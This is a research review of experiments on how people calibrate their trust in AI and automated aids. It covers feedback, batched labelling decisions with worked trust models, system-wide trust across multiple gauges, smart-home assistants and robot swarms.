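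Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked whether a good introduction to a system helps people calibrate their trust in it. They gave 418 people in the UK, who did not need medical training, one of five introductions to an AI that classifies skin lesions. One introduction showed that slightly blurring or rotating a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction. Each participant then rated 15 predictions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy, without seeing the true diagnoses. The researchers expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases but found no evidence that it did. This is only weak evidence against improvement, because their attempts to model calibration case by case did not produce reliable estimates.

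Ventura and colleagues claim that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. Participants received one of five sets of cases, in which the AI performed better or worse. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introduction for about 3%. Part of this gap comes from how they measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's rating and the AI's performance on that person's set. If everyone gave a rating of 70, people whose AI had been 70% accurate would count as perfectly calibrated and people whose AI had been 50% accurate would be 20 points off, even though nobody had adjusted their rating to the AI's performance. In the raw trust ratings, the set accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction for a further 5.4%, so people did react to what they saw, but not strongly.

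In the third study, Jones and colleagues tracked how students' trust in a chatbot changed from one conversation to the next as they discussed reasoning questions with it. In the first experiment, students learned the right answer each time. When an always-right chatbot disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. With an always-wrong chatbot, the share fell from 56% to 35%. In the second experiment, students got no feedback, and their trust in the two chatbots did not diverge in this way. On the fifth question, they went along with the always-right chatbot 90% of the time and the always-wrong one 89%.

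Students' opinions of the chatbot followed a similar pattern to their reliance on it. Students with feedback rated their likelihood of taking its advice in real life at 4.1 out of 7 if it had always been right and 2.5 if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Students without feedback did notice some difference, though, because they reported fewer errors from the always-right chatbot.

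Reliance on the chatbot was high from the beginning and fell when people saw evidence of errors. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and rely on it more as it proved reliable. A third experiment showed that these effects don't depend on conversation. When the assistant displayed an answer without arguing for it, students who received feedback followed a previously reliable assistant 25% of the time and an unreliable one 6%. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

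### When trust follows accuracy

The studies differ in several ways at once, so a side-by-side comparison can suggest causes but not prove them.

| Study | Right answer shown each time? | How accuracy varied | Did trust follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | yes | four steady systems, 70% to 100% | yes, on average |
| Strickland and colleagues | yes | sudden shifts of 15 to 60 points | yes, with a lag (judged reliability) |
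| Holland and Neyedli | yes | steps of 10 points, between 50% and 100% | no |
| Jones and colleagues | yes | 0%, 50% or 100% | yes for the always-wrong chatbot |
| Jones and colleagues | no | 0%, 50% or 100% | not clearly |
| Rittenberg and colleagues | no | gradual, between 50% and 100% | not when reliability rose from 50% |
| Holland and colleagues | no | steps of 10 points, between 50% and 100% | no, though reliance did |
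| Schlicker and colleagues | no | fell from 90% to 0% | barely |
| Ventura and colleagues | no | five sets of cases | weakly at most |

Feedback after each case comes closest to being a requirement for trust to follow performance. The best evidence is the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, which randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not and kept everything else the same. The colour task shows that feedback alone is not enough. People who label data usually can't be given feedback, because the employer is paying them to find the right answer. Trust may therefore not have followed accuracy even in the single-item condition of the 2021 batching experiment.

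The size of the gap in accuracy also matters, largely for statistical reasons. Over 30 glasses, a monitor that is 90% accurate makes three errors on average and one that is 80% accurate makes six, but both numbers vary by chance. In about 18% of such comparisons, the better monitor makes at least as many errors as the worse one. Even an observer with a perfect memory would often be unsure which was which, so Yu's participants, unsurprisingly, did not reliably separate the two. After only five conversations, Jones's students gave nearly the same rating to a chatbot that had been right half the time in the first four (3.9) as to one that had been right every time (4.1). They marked down only the one that had always been wrong.

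People also seem to notice a gap more easily when prompted to look for it. Yu's participants knew that a new monitor had arrived and had a perfect one to compare it with. The colour aid, by contrast, remained the same aid while its reliability gradually rose or fell, and nothing prompted people to reconsider.

The timing of an error can change trust even when accuracy is the same. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people each saw 14 images classified by an AI that made one false alarm or none. Participants played military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media, and rated their trust once, at the end. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a serious false alarm came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor one came last. The clear differences were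 all in the military scenario, and the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant when the researchers excluded participants who had seen no error.

The finding that late errors hurt trust most seems to contradict the Dalhousie experiments, in which the beginning mattered most, but the studies measured trust differently. Freel and colleagues asked for a rating moments after the last image, when a final error was still fresh. Holland and Neyedli took 30 ratings over 300 images, which would even out such short-lived reactions. Early experience could set the general level of trust while the latest error lowers it temporarily. No study here tested both effects over a long series.

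Users can also judge a system by using their own skill, which is their only way to judge it when nobody reveals the right answer. Someone who knows the answer can tell when the system is wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers, the user alone is right with probability *a*, the system is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). Each extra percentage point of system accuracy therefore raises agreement by 2*a* − 1 percentage points.

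| User's own accuracy | Agreement with a 90% system | Agreement with a 60% system |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 59% |
| 75% | 70% | 55% |
| 60% | 58% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A good system agrees with an expert far more often than a poor one does, but it agrees no more often with someone who is guessing, so working through more cases doesn't help that person tell the two apart. People doing the colour task were close to guessing, since the images were split 51 to 49 and the 2024 study kept anyone who got at least 56.7% right unaided. Without feedback, those participants had little chance of noticing that the aid had changed. Jones's students were better able to judge the chatbot's answers on questions they felt sure about. In the first conversation, before the chatbot had any record, they accepted its answer 84% of the time when it was true and 57% when it was false. On questions they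 felt unsure about, whether the answer was true made no significant difference.

Skill helps people judge an aid only if they believe their own answers. According to Rittenberg and colleagues, the aid's reliability affected trust more when users were more self-confident. A help-desk employee who can see that a message about a lost parcel belongs under "delivery" is less likely to accept a program's choice of "billing". The physicians show the opposite case. If they were right about three times in four on their own, they would have agreed with the AI on about seven of the first ten recordings and on two or three of the last ten. Most did not report noticing this large change, and those who had committed to a diagnosis beforehand noticed no more often than the rest.

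## Why might grouping decisions lower trust in an accurate system?

The abstract of the 2021 labelling experiment does not settle whether batching lowers trust in an accurate system, but there are at least five reasons why it might:

- A batch is more likely than a single case to contain an error, so users meet errors in a larger share of their decisions.
- A verdict on a whole batch tells users less about the system than ten verdicts on single cases.
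- One wrong action affects many cases.
- Users have less control if they can only accept or reject the whole batch.
- Users may blame the system for a badly formed group, even when every label in it is right.

Nobody seems to have tested any of these explanations on batches of decisions while holding the others constant. The closest experiments are about single cases or medical choices. Arithmetic can at least show when more frequent errors and coarser feedback would affect trust.

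### Errors turn up in more decisions

Suppose a program sorts 95% of help-desk messages correctly and its errors are independent, so an error on one message doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. The chance that a batch of ten contains no errors is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An employee would therefore find an error in 5% of single decisions but in about 40% of batches, even though the program is equally accurate in both formats.

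A simple model can translate this into trust. Let trust rise by 1 point after a flawless decision and fall by 2 points after a flawed one, since failures usually move trust more than successes do. For a program with accuracy *p* and batches of *n* messages, the average change per decision is

*pⁿ* × 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*) × 2 = 3*pⁿ* − 2

For the 95% program, the batch size alone decides whether trust rises or falls:

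| Messages per decision | Chance of at least one error | Average change in trust per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | +0.85 |
| 5 | 23% | +0.32 |
| 7 | 30% | +0.10 |
| 8 | 34% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 40% | −0.20 |
| 20 | 64% | −0.92 |

With batches of ten, a program has to be more than 96% accurate for trust to rise at all.

The steps of 1 and 2 points are invented, but researchers have measured real ones. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each of 40 decisions. When their first answer was right and they kept it, their trust rose by 1.2 points if the aid was right and fell by 3.7 if it was wrong. With those steps, trust in the 95% program would on average rise by just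 under 1 point per single message and fall by about 0.8 points per batch of ten.

But these steps are reactions to single recommendations, and a batch with nine right labels and one wrong may not feel like a plain failure. The whole effect depends on how people react to such a batch. If a flawed batch lowers trust by less than about 1.5 times the amount a flawless one raises it, trust in the 95% program still rises.

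The model also lets trust grow without limit, whereas rating scales have a maximum. In a more realistic version, each flawless decision closes a tenth of the gap to full trust, and each flawed decision removes a fifth of the trust the employee still has. Trust in the 95% program then settles at around 90% of the maximum for single messages and 43% for batches of ten, so the effect remains when trust is limited.

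Grouping decisions lowers trust much less when the errors fall in the same batch. Suppose an employee's trust rises one point after a flawless batch and falls two points after a flawed one, and the system mislabels five of 100 messages, shown in ten batches. If all five errors fall in one batch, trust rises by 9 − 2 = 7 points, or 0.7 per batch. If they fall in five different batches, trust changes by 5 − 10 = −5 points. Trust rises as long as the errors stay within three of the ten batches, which a system that groups similar messages may well achieve.

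The effect also disappears if employees count errors instead of flawed batches. Suppose they add 1 point for every right label and subtract 2 for every wrong one, whether messages come singly or in batches. An average batch of ten has 9.5 right labels and 0.5 wrong ones, so it adds 8.5 points, ten times the average of 0.85 for a single message.

It is not known whether people count individual errors or groups that contain errors. One experiment that seems relevant is reported in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020). In it, 153 crowd workers checked 90 images in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone saw 18 images with errors, over three rounds of 30 images. Errors became rarer from round to round for some people (nine, six, three), became more common for others, and stayed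 at six per round for the rest. Trust at the end did not detectably depend on the pattern. This is what one would expect if people count errors, but also if they count flawed rounds, because all three rounds contained errors in every pattern. Participants also judged the images one at a time. A better test would present decisions in batches to two sets of people, with the same number of errors clustered in a few batches for one set and scattered across many for the other.

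An employee also has to notice an error before it can lower their trust. If they spot only half of the wrong labels, the 95% program looks 97.5% accurate to them, and their trust rises by 0.33 points per batch. Their trust falls only if they spot about four in five errors. If batches lower trust because errors are more frequent, employees who read carefully should lose the most trust, and those who accept batches unread should lose none. An experimenter could check this by asking participants afterwards which labels were wrong, or by recording how long they spent on each batch.

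Active learning also affects how many errors people see, because it tends to leave the easier records for the batches. In *In Automation We Trust*, Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020) compared several policies for choosing which images people label and found that the choice significantly influenced analysts' trust in the classifier. In a working labelling system, putting easier records in the batches could offset the effect of batching. If the program is right on 80% of the difficult messages that the employee labels singly and on 98% of the easier ones that arrive in batches of ten, then by the same model trust rises by nearly the same amount in both formats, 0.40 points per single message and 0.45 points per batch.

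### A verdict on ten cases says less than ten verdicts

People might also fail to tell a good system from a poor one when decisions are grouped, because a batch gives them less information. With 100 single messages, a program that is right 70% of the time would fail to outscore one that is right 50% of the time in only about one of every 500 comparisons.

In batches of ten, the 70% program produces a flawless batch 2.8% of the time and the 50% program 0.1% of the time. If an employee sees ten batches from each program and notes only whether each batch was flawless, all twenty will be flawed about three times out of four. The employee then has no reason, based on that record, to trust one program more than the other.

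An employee who reads every message still sees, on average, three errors per batch from the 70% program and five from the 50% program. They lose this information only if they stop reading or never learn which labels were wrong. Stopping early makes sense when they can only accept or reject the whole batch, because after the first error the remaining messages can't change the decision. An employee who does this still reads about 3.2 messages per batch from the 70% program and about two from the 50% program. People could notice that one program's errors appear sooner, but that is a much weaker signal than a count of 70 correct labels against 50.

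Coarse feedback matters far less when both programs are good. Over 100 single messages, a program that is 99% accurate fails to beat one that is 95% accurate about 6% of the time. If the employee only counts flawless batches of ten, this rises to about 8%. At these accuracies, most flawed batches contain a single error, so counting flawed batches is nearly the same as counting errors.

The trust model with steps of 1 and 2 points gives the following results for all four programs:

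| Program's accuracy | Average change per single message | Average change per batch of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | +0.97 | +0.71 |
| 95% | +0.85 | −0.20 |
| 70% | +0.10 | −1.92 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −2.00 |

Batching lowers every figure in the table, but it narrows some gaps between programs and widens others. The gap between the 70% and 50% programs shrinks from 0.60 points to 0.08, so people would hardly distinguish them. The gap between the 99% and 95% programs grows from 0.12 to 0.92 points per decision. Trust in the 95% program falls while people become, if anything, more sensitive to the difference between it and the 99% program.

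Lower trust and trust that no longer tracks accuracy may therefore have different causes, so finding one does not explain the other. An experiment with programs that are 95% and 60% accurate could find lower trust in the good program but still a clear gap in trust between the two. An experiment with programs that are 70% and 50% accurate could find no gap because nearly every batch contained an error, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that people can't calibrate their trust in batches. Researchers who compare the two formats should work out beforehand how many flawless batches each system will produce.

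### More depends on each click

An employee who accepts a single wrong suggestion misfiles one message. If the program has put ten delivery messages under "billing", accepting the batch misfiles all ten. People might trust a system less if they feel that one careless click could misfile so many messages, even when the total number of wrong labels is the same.

This explanation and the one about frequent errors imply opposite effects of clustering errors on trust. If people react to how often they meet an error, putting all the errors in one batch should protect trust because fewer batches are flawed. But one click on that batch does far more harm, which should lower trust if people react to the worst possible outcome. Comparing clustered and scattered errors would help show which matters more.

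The best available evidence on serious errors comes from the false-alarm experiment by Freel and colleagues, who first asked a separate group of 117 people which false alarms they considered severe. One participant in the experiment wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Average trust was 3.03 out of 5 in the conditions with severe errors and 3.27 in those with minor ones. Both averages include people assigned to see no error, so the true difference between a severe and a minor error was probably larger. Among people who did see an error, severity and timing each had a barely significant effect (p = 0.043 and p = 0.047).

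That remark describes someone who doesn't just count errors, so a single disastrous batch could plausibly outweigh nine good ones. But in this experiment, severity depended on what the AI had mistaken for a threat, and each error affected only one image. A billing clerk who misfiles ten routine messages has made a larger mistake than one who misfiles a single message, but it may not feel grave. The experiment also included only false alarms, so it can't show how people react when a system misses something.

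Freel and colleagues found low trust after a late, severe error, and this effect could matter more for batches. With the 95% program, the last decision before a final questionnaire contains at least one error 5% of the time for single messages and 40% of the time for batches of ten. If a recent error temporarily lowers ratings, people who work in batches will give lower ratings on average, even if the format has no lasting effect on their trust. However, Freel and colleagues did not test batches, and a batch that appears all at once has no last message. An experimenter could control for recent errors by making sure that the final decision contains an error in both formats or in neither.

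People may also be more cautious about groups than about individuals. In 1990 Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported that doctors and students often made different medical choices for one patient than for a group of similar patients. In one scenario, students were more likely to recommend a risky treatment for a single woman with a blood condition than for many such women, although the treatment was favorable on average. If people treat automated suggestions the same way, they might accept the program's label for one message but reject the same label for ten.

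Later studies give little support to this difference. DeKay and colleagues repeated the blood-condition scenario in 2000 with a sample large enough to detect the original effect and did not find it. With clearer answer options, people were slightly more willing to recommend the treatment for the group. Hux, Levinton and Naylor found in 1994 that doctors were about as willing to prescribe a drug to one patient as to recommend it in a guideline for all. In another experiment, doctors and students ranked nine flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine for either one patient or 1,000, and the number of patients hardly changed the rankings. Students who had ranked the options for one patient still predicted that vaccination would look better for 1,000.

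Some of the original difference may come from wording. People naturally give chances as percentages for one patient and as numbers of people for a group, and Redelmeier and Tversky's materials changed the wording along with the number of patients. In the flu experiment, people deciding for 1,000 patients liked vaccination better when they read numbers of people instead of percentages. A batch interface could create the same problem. "95% likely to be right" beside one message and "about one of these labels may be wrong" above a batch of twenty describe the same accuracy, but the second wording draws attention to an error.

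Research on gambling even suggests the opposite. Many people refuse a single bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but accept 100 such bets in a row. Accepting the series is reasonable because the chance of losing money overall is less than one in a thousand. An employee who reasoned the same way about labels would happily accept batches of ten from the 95% program, because at least nine of the ten labels would be right in 91% of batches.

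Whether people reason this way seems to depend on whether they think gains in one case can make up for losses in another. Money won on one bet can offset money lost on the next, but one patient's recovery does not compensate another for a bad reaction. In studies by DeKay and Kim, repeating a gamble did less than usual to make it attractive when people felt that the outcomes could not offset each other. Training labels are more like money, because a model can learn well from a thousand examples even if some are wrong, whereas a good answer to one customer does not make up for a bad answer to another. Batching might therefore meet more resistance at a help desk than in a data-labelling job, even with the same program and the same messages.

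None of the medical studies involved an automated system, so they can show how people feel about risk to groups but not whether people would trust a program less. The participants were also only given a description of a group of patients, whereas an employee has ten actual messages on the screen and can look for the wrong one.

### Users lose control over single cases

Losing the option to change single labels could have a large effect on trust. Honeycutt and colleagues report that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. That finding is about reliance, though, and people may rely on a system more without trusting it more.

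Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest one way control could protect trust. When people started with the right answer and the aid gave a wrong one, their trust fell by 3.7 points if they kept their answer and by 5.0 if they switched and ended up wrong. The aid's error reduced trust less when it did no harm. An employee who can take a stray delivery message out of a billing batch also prevents the harm, but has no good option if they can only accept or reject the whole batch. If each flawed batch then reduces trust more than a harmless error would, an all-or-nothing format could lower trust in the same program further.

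The 2020 face-detection experiment suggests the opposite. Some participants could only say whether the boxes in each image were right. Others also corrected errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones, and believed that the AI would learn from their corrections. This second group had more control but trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate. The difference in trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the ratings. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to trust a system more if it improved after their corrections, but the loss of trust did not depend on whether it improved.

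One suggested explanation is that people remember errors more easily because correcting them takes time and effort, while they pass quickly over the right answers. This effect could be stronger with batches. If rejecting a batch means relabelling ten messages by hand, one wrong label creates a minute of extra work for the employee, who may well remember it when asked how much they trust the program.

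But unlike the rest, the participants who made corrections also expected the AI to learn and waited 45 seconds after each round while it supposedly updated. To separate these influences, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) added two conditions in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. In one, people corrected errors without believing that the AI would learn. In the other, they believed it would learn but only marked its answers as right or wrong. The AI's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

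Neither correcting errors nor expecting the AI to learn had a significant effect on trust among the 107 participants. The effect of corrections on estimated accuracy just missed significance. The clearest difference was that people who corrected errors thought the AI had improved less, or got worse, over time than people who only marked its answers did. The abstract states that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, which was true of the 2020 experiment but goes beyond the new results. The new study also reuses the 2020 data for two of its four conditions, so it is not an independent replication. Its results are compatible with a small loss of trust from correcting errors but do not confirm one.

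Two more experiments in the same paper used a task closer to sorting messages. A program classified textbook passages as history or computer science, again with 80% accuracy, and displayed the five words that contributed most to its choice. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected wrong classifications, and some also revised the list of words. Giving feedback had no detectable effect on trust among the 144 crowd workers in the first experiment or the 94 students in the second.

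Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference between the tasks lies in subjectivity. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, but people can disagree about which words matter, so revising the list may feel more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking than fixing its errors. This explains the results only in part, because the passages did have a right answer, and people who corrected the program's classification were fixing objective errors, yet their trust did not detectably fall. The words on the screen may have helped by giving people a reason for each mistake. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within one task, so they cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences between faces and text.

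All of these participants handled one item at a time. Their results show that more opportunity to correct a system doesn't guarantee more trust in it, but offer little evidence about the effect of losing the ability to correct single items within a batch. To test that, an experimenter could give everyone identical batches and let half of them remove individual messages. If control matters most, those who can remove messages should trust the program more. If the effort of correcting errors matters most, they should trust it no more, or even less, unless removing a message takes less work than dealing with a rejected batch. The experimenter would need to keep the work equal for both groups, because otherwise a difference in trust could reflect annoyance at the extra labelling.

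### The system gets the blame for a bad group

A batch can look wrong without containing any errors. For example, ten messages correctly labeled "billing" might include a question about an invoice, a request for a refund, an expired credit card and a complaint about a currency conversion. Because the messages have little else in common, the employee can't see at a glance why they belong together, has to read each one carefully, and may decide that the program is careless. Ten questions about the same invoice would take a few seconds to check and leave a better impression, even though the labels would be no more accurate.

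Batches that look muddled could lower trust even if errors, stakes and control had no effect. In the simple trust model, a 99% accurate program normally gains 0.71 points of trust per batch of ten decisions. If a fifth of its flawless batches look muddled and the employee counts them as failures, the gain drops to 0.17 points.

This may not be a mistake by the employee, because a program that forms confusing groups is less helpful to someone who has to check them. If the questionnaire refers to "the system", a lower rating may be a fair judgement of the labels and the grouping together. Lower trust becomes a calibration problem when the employee also doubts the program's labels for single messages, which the grouping doesn't affect.

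This explanation seems to have no direct test, though one would be easy to run. An experimenter could take 100 correctly labelled messages and, within each label, batch them either by similarity or at random. Participants would rate their trust in the system and separately estimate how many labels were right. If random batches lowered the trust rating but not the estimate, people would be treating poor grouping as a separate fault from wrong labels. If the estimate also fell, they would be mistaking poor grouping for wrong labels.

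## Does one faulty part lower trust in a whole set of machines?

An employee who finds one wrong label in a batch of ten may start to doubt the other nine. Hardly anyone has studied this within batches, but since the early 1990s psychologists have studied something similar in people who supervise several machines at once. In most of their experiments, a faulty machine made people trust or use the working machines around it less, though there are clear exceptions.

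### Four gauges, one of them faulty

Suppose an operator watches four gauges in a cockpit. Each gauge has its own automated aid, which reports whether the reading is normal. Three of the aids are always right, and the fourth is right 70% of the time.

An operator who judges the aids separately (component-specific trust) sees three perfect aids and a poor one. An operator who pools them completely (system-wide trust in its purest form) credits each aid with the average reliability of the set, which is 92.5%. Many people probably fall somewhere in between, which a simple formula can express:

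perceived reliability of an aid = (1 − *w*) × its own reliability + *w* × the average of the set

| Weight *w* | Each sound aid | Faulty aid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (component-specific) | 100% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 81% |
| 1 (fully system-wide) | 92.5% | 92.5% |

An operator who pools the aids relies too little on the sound ones and too much on the faulty one. With full pooling, the operator underestimates each sound aid by 7.5 points and overestimates the faulty one by 22.5.

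Researchers speak of system-wide trust even when pooling is only partial. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022), any spread of distrust from one part to another is enough. An operator with a weight of 0.1 therefore falls into the same category as one with a weight of 1, although the first operator's trust is nearly well calibrated.

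Some pooling is also reasonable when people know little about the machines. Suppose the operator has just learned that one aid is only 70% reliable, and thinks there is an even chance that a second aid has the same defect. A defective aid gives *n* right answers in a row with probability 0.7ⁿ, and a sound aid is always right, so after *n* right answers the probability of a defect is 0.7ⁿ ÷ (1 + 0.7ⁿ). This probability falls from 50% at the start to 26% after three right answers and 3% after ten. Doubting all four aids is therefore reasonable on the first morning but much less so a week later, provided the operator finds out which answers were right.

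### From two gauges to eight

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested the two predictions against each other. Their 36 participants monitored two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had an aid of different reliability, which participants could agree with or ignore. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, report that the aids in this line of work were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one overall estimate, as the theory of system-wide trust predicts.

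The sample was small and came from a single university. Rice and colleagues also point out that, with only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half of the system. Pooling has its largest effect in a set this small. If one aid is 70% reliable and the rest are perfect, full pooling lowers the perceived reliability of each perfect aid by 15 percentage points with two gauges, 7.5 with four and under 4 with eight.

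Later experiments therefore added gauges. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still showed a largely system-wide pattern. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges, only one of which had an unreliable aid. That aid's errors still lowered trust in the seven perfect aids, and false alarms lowered it more than missed failures did.

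If people were simply averaging, the effect should have been small with eight gauges. A large effect would suggest that people react more to the presence of a fault than to its share of the system. But the gauge experiments used different tasks and types of error, so they cannot show whether the effect shrinks with more gauges, as averaging predicts.

These experiments mainly measured how people used the aids, and the researchers inferred trust from that. But someone busy with a tracking task may treat two aids alike because keeping track of each one's record takes effort, even if they trust one more than the other. Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, examined both trust and use. Participants monitored two drones while also managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. They appeared to trust and use a perfectly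 reliable drone less when the other was unreliable, so the effect does not seem to be limited to behaviour.

### When people know nothing about the other parts

Rice and colleagues also tested whether distrust spreads when people only read about a failure. They asked 94 people to imagine either a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake or the same flight without the failure. Participants then rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video monitor from −3 to +3. In a second study, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, with or without a broken low-fuel light, and rated equipment such as the cruise control and antilock brakes.

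Trust was lower after the failure in both studies, even in devices that had not failed, but the drop varied by device. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, which covers a similar oxygen-mask scenario, reports that trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

The best predictor of how far distrust spread was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail. It explained 21% of the variation in the flight study and 18% in the car study. Age, income, education and familiarity with automation did not help predict how far distrust spread.

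Rice and colleagues see these results as evidence that system-wide trust is robust, but the scenarios tested something different from the gauge experiments because participants had no record of how the autopilot or the brakes had performed. A passenger who learns of one fault may reasonably wonder about the airline's maintenance, much like the operator on the first morning. People who still doubt a reliable gauge after watching it work correctly many times are ignoring evidence that these participants never had.

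Spillover also occurs beyond the parts of a single vehicle, and with people as well as machines. In the first experiment of *The AI Double Standard* (2024), with 720 participants, an immoral act by a chatbot or a human assistant worsened people's moral judgements of that assistant and of its whole group. Those were judgements of character, though, and a person can think an assistant immoral without thinking it inaccurate.

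### When people do tell the parts apart

In the earliest experiments on this question, people's trust in one part of a system could change without a change in their trust in the other parts. Lopez and colleagues recount that in the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem sometimes failed while the other two worked perfectly.

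Participants in Lee and Moray's experiments had several sessions with the plant. According to Lopez and colleagues, only three studies of trust in multi-part systems ran over several days, and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. This fits the idea that people judge the parts together at first, then separately as they gather evidence. But those studies also differed from the gauge experiments in other ways, such as letting people take manual control, and nobody seems to have tracked the same people from first impressions to long experience.

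Shorter attempts to help people judge the parts separately have mostly failed. Walliser and colleagues gave people performance feedback on every component. People distinguished the components better, but an unreliable one still lowered trust in the others. Kluck and colleagues gave some participants four identical-looking drones and others four that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Both groups showed system-wide trust. People may have noticed the differences but still thought of each machine as just another drone.

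### A smart home with one voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tried a more human way to distinguish the parts, using names and voices. The 82 students in their analysis used a simulated phone app to set the brightness of the lights in four rooms. For each room, they could move a slider themselves or leave it to a voice assistant. Half of the participants had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a separately named and voiced assistant for each room.

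During the first 12 rounds, the automation worked perfectly in every room. Over the next 48, it worked only 60% of the time in the living room but still worked perfectly in the other rooms. After each delegated job, the assistant reported whether it had set the lights in that room correctly, so participants could easily tell where the fault was. They rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after round 12 and again after round 60.

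| Room | One voice, before → after | Four voices, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Living room (fell to 60%) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 |
| Dining room | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room, with small, non-significant drops elsewhere. With one voice, trust in the three rooms without faults rose by about 19 points on average. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, because a fault in one room coincided with changes in all of them. But the theory predicts that a faulty part lowers trust in the others, and here that trust rose. The result looks more like a contrast effect, in which perfect lights seem better next to faulty ones. Lopez and colleagues mention an earlier example from Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*.

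The four voices helped if the goal was to keep trust in the sound rooms steady, but the single voice did better if the goal was for trust to match performance. At the end, people with one voice trusted the sound rooms 44 points more than the faulty one, while people with four voices trusted them only 18 points more. An average rating of 65 also seems more fitting than one of 42 for the sound rooms, which had never made an error.

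The experiment also cannot show that human qualities caused the difference, because both groups heard humanlike voices and only the number of assistants varied. Four text labels with different names might have had the same effect.

Another difficulty is that no group used a house where all four rooms worked without error. Participants delegated each room only about a third of the time, so they had seen each assistant work about four times before the first rating. By the second rating, those with one voice had delegated each fault-free room about 24 more times without an error. Their trust might have risen just as much without any fault in the living room. Lopez and colleagues consider this explanation but favour their own. Simple learning does not explain why trust did not rise among people with four voices, who had also seen about 17 more successes per fault-free room.

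Behaviour did not clearly follow the trust ratings. After the fault, people delegated the living room less and the fault-free rooms more, and the number of voices had no detectable effect on either change. Average delegation of the fault-free rooms rose from 34% to 51% among people with one voice and stayed at about 35% among people with four, but individuals varied so much that this difference could be chance.

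Lopez and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to judge each part separately when they have time and can do the work themselves. Their participants had no deadline, no second task and no penalty for poor results. In many of the studies that found system-wide trust, participants worked under time pressure or had a demanding second task, which may have left them little attention for tracking how each part performed.

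### Swarms: many robots, one judgement

A robot swarm consists of dozens or hundreds of robots that follow simple local rules, such as matching the direction of their nearest neighbours. The supervisor steers the whole group and cannot realistically judge each robot by its own record, so researchers have asked how trust in the swarm changes as more of its robots fail.

In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues had 23 people supervise simulated swarms of 256 robots that searched for targets. One minute into each three-minute search, between 5% and 50% of the robots failed, and participants could then change the swarm's direction once. Average ratings of the swarm's trustworthiness fell from 3.67 out of 5 when 5% of the robots failed to 3.09 when half did, but the effect of the failures was not statistically significant.

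This result is weak evidence against an effect. The pandemic cut recruitment short, so the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects. Participants also steered the swarms, so they saw different searches even when the same share of robots had failed. In an earlier experiment by the same team, everyone watched the same recordings, and people were less willing to rely on swarms that had lost more robots.

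Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) studied this question again in an online study, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*. People were less willing to rely on swarms with more failed robots, even after the researchers statistically accounted for how many targets each swarm found. People also thought these swarms were worse at staying together and avoiding obstacles, and searched less efficiently. In *Is something amiss?*, a paper on whether people can spot failing robots, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2021) note that in one case people were least willing to trust the swarms with the most failed robots with future searches, even though those swarms had collected the most.

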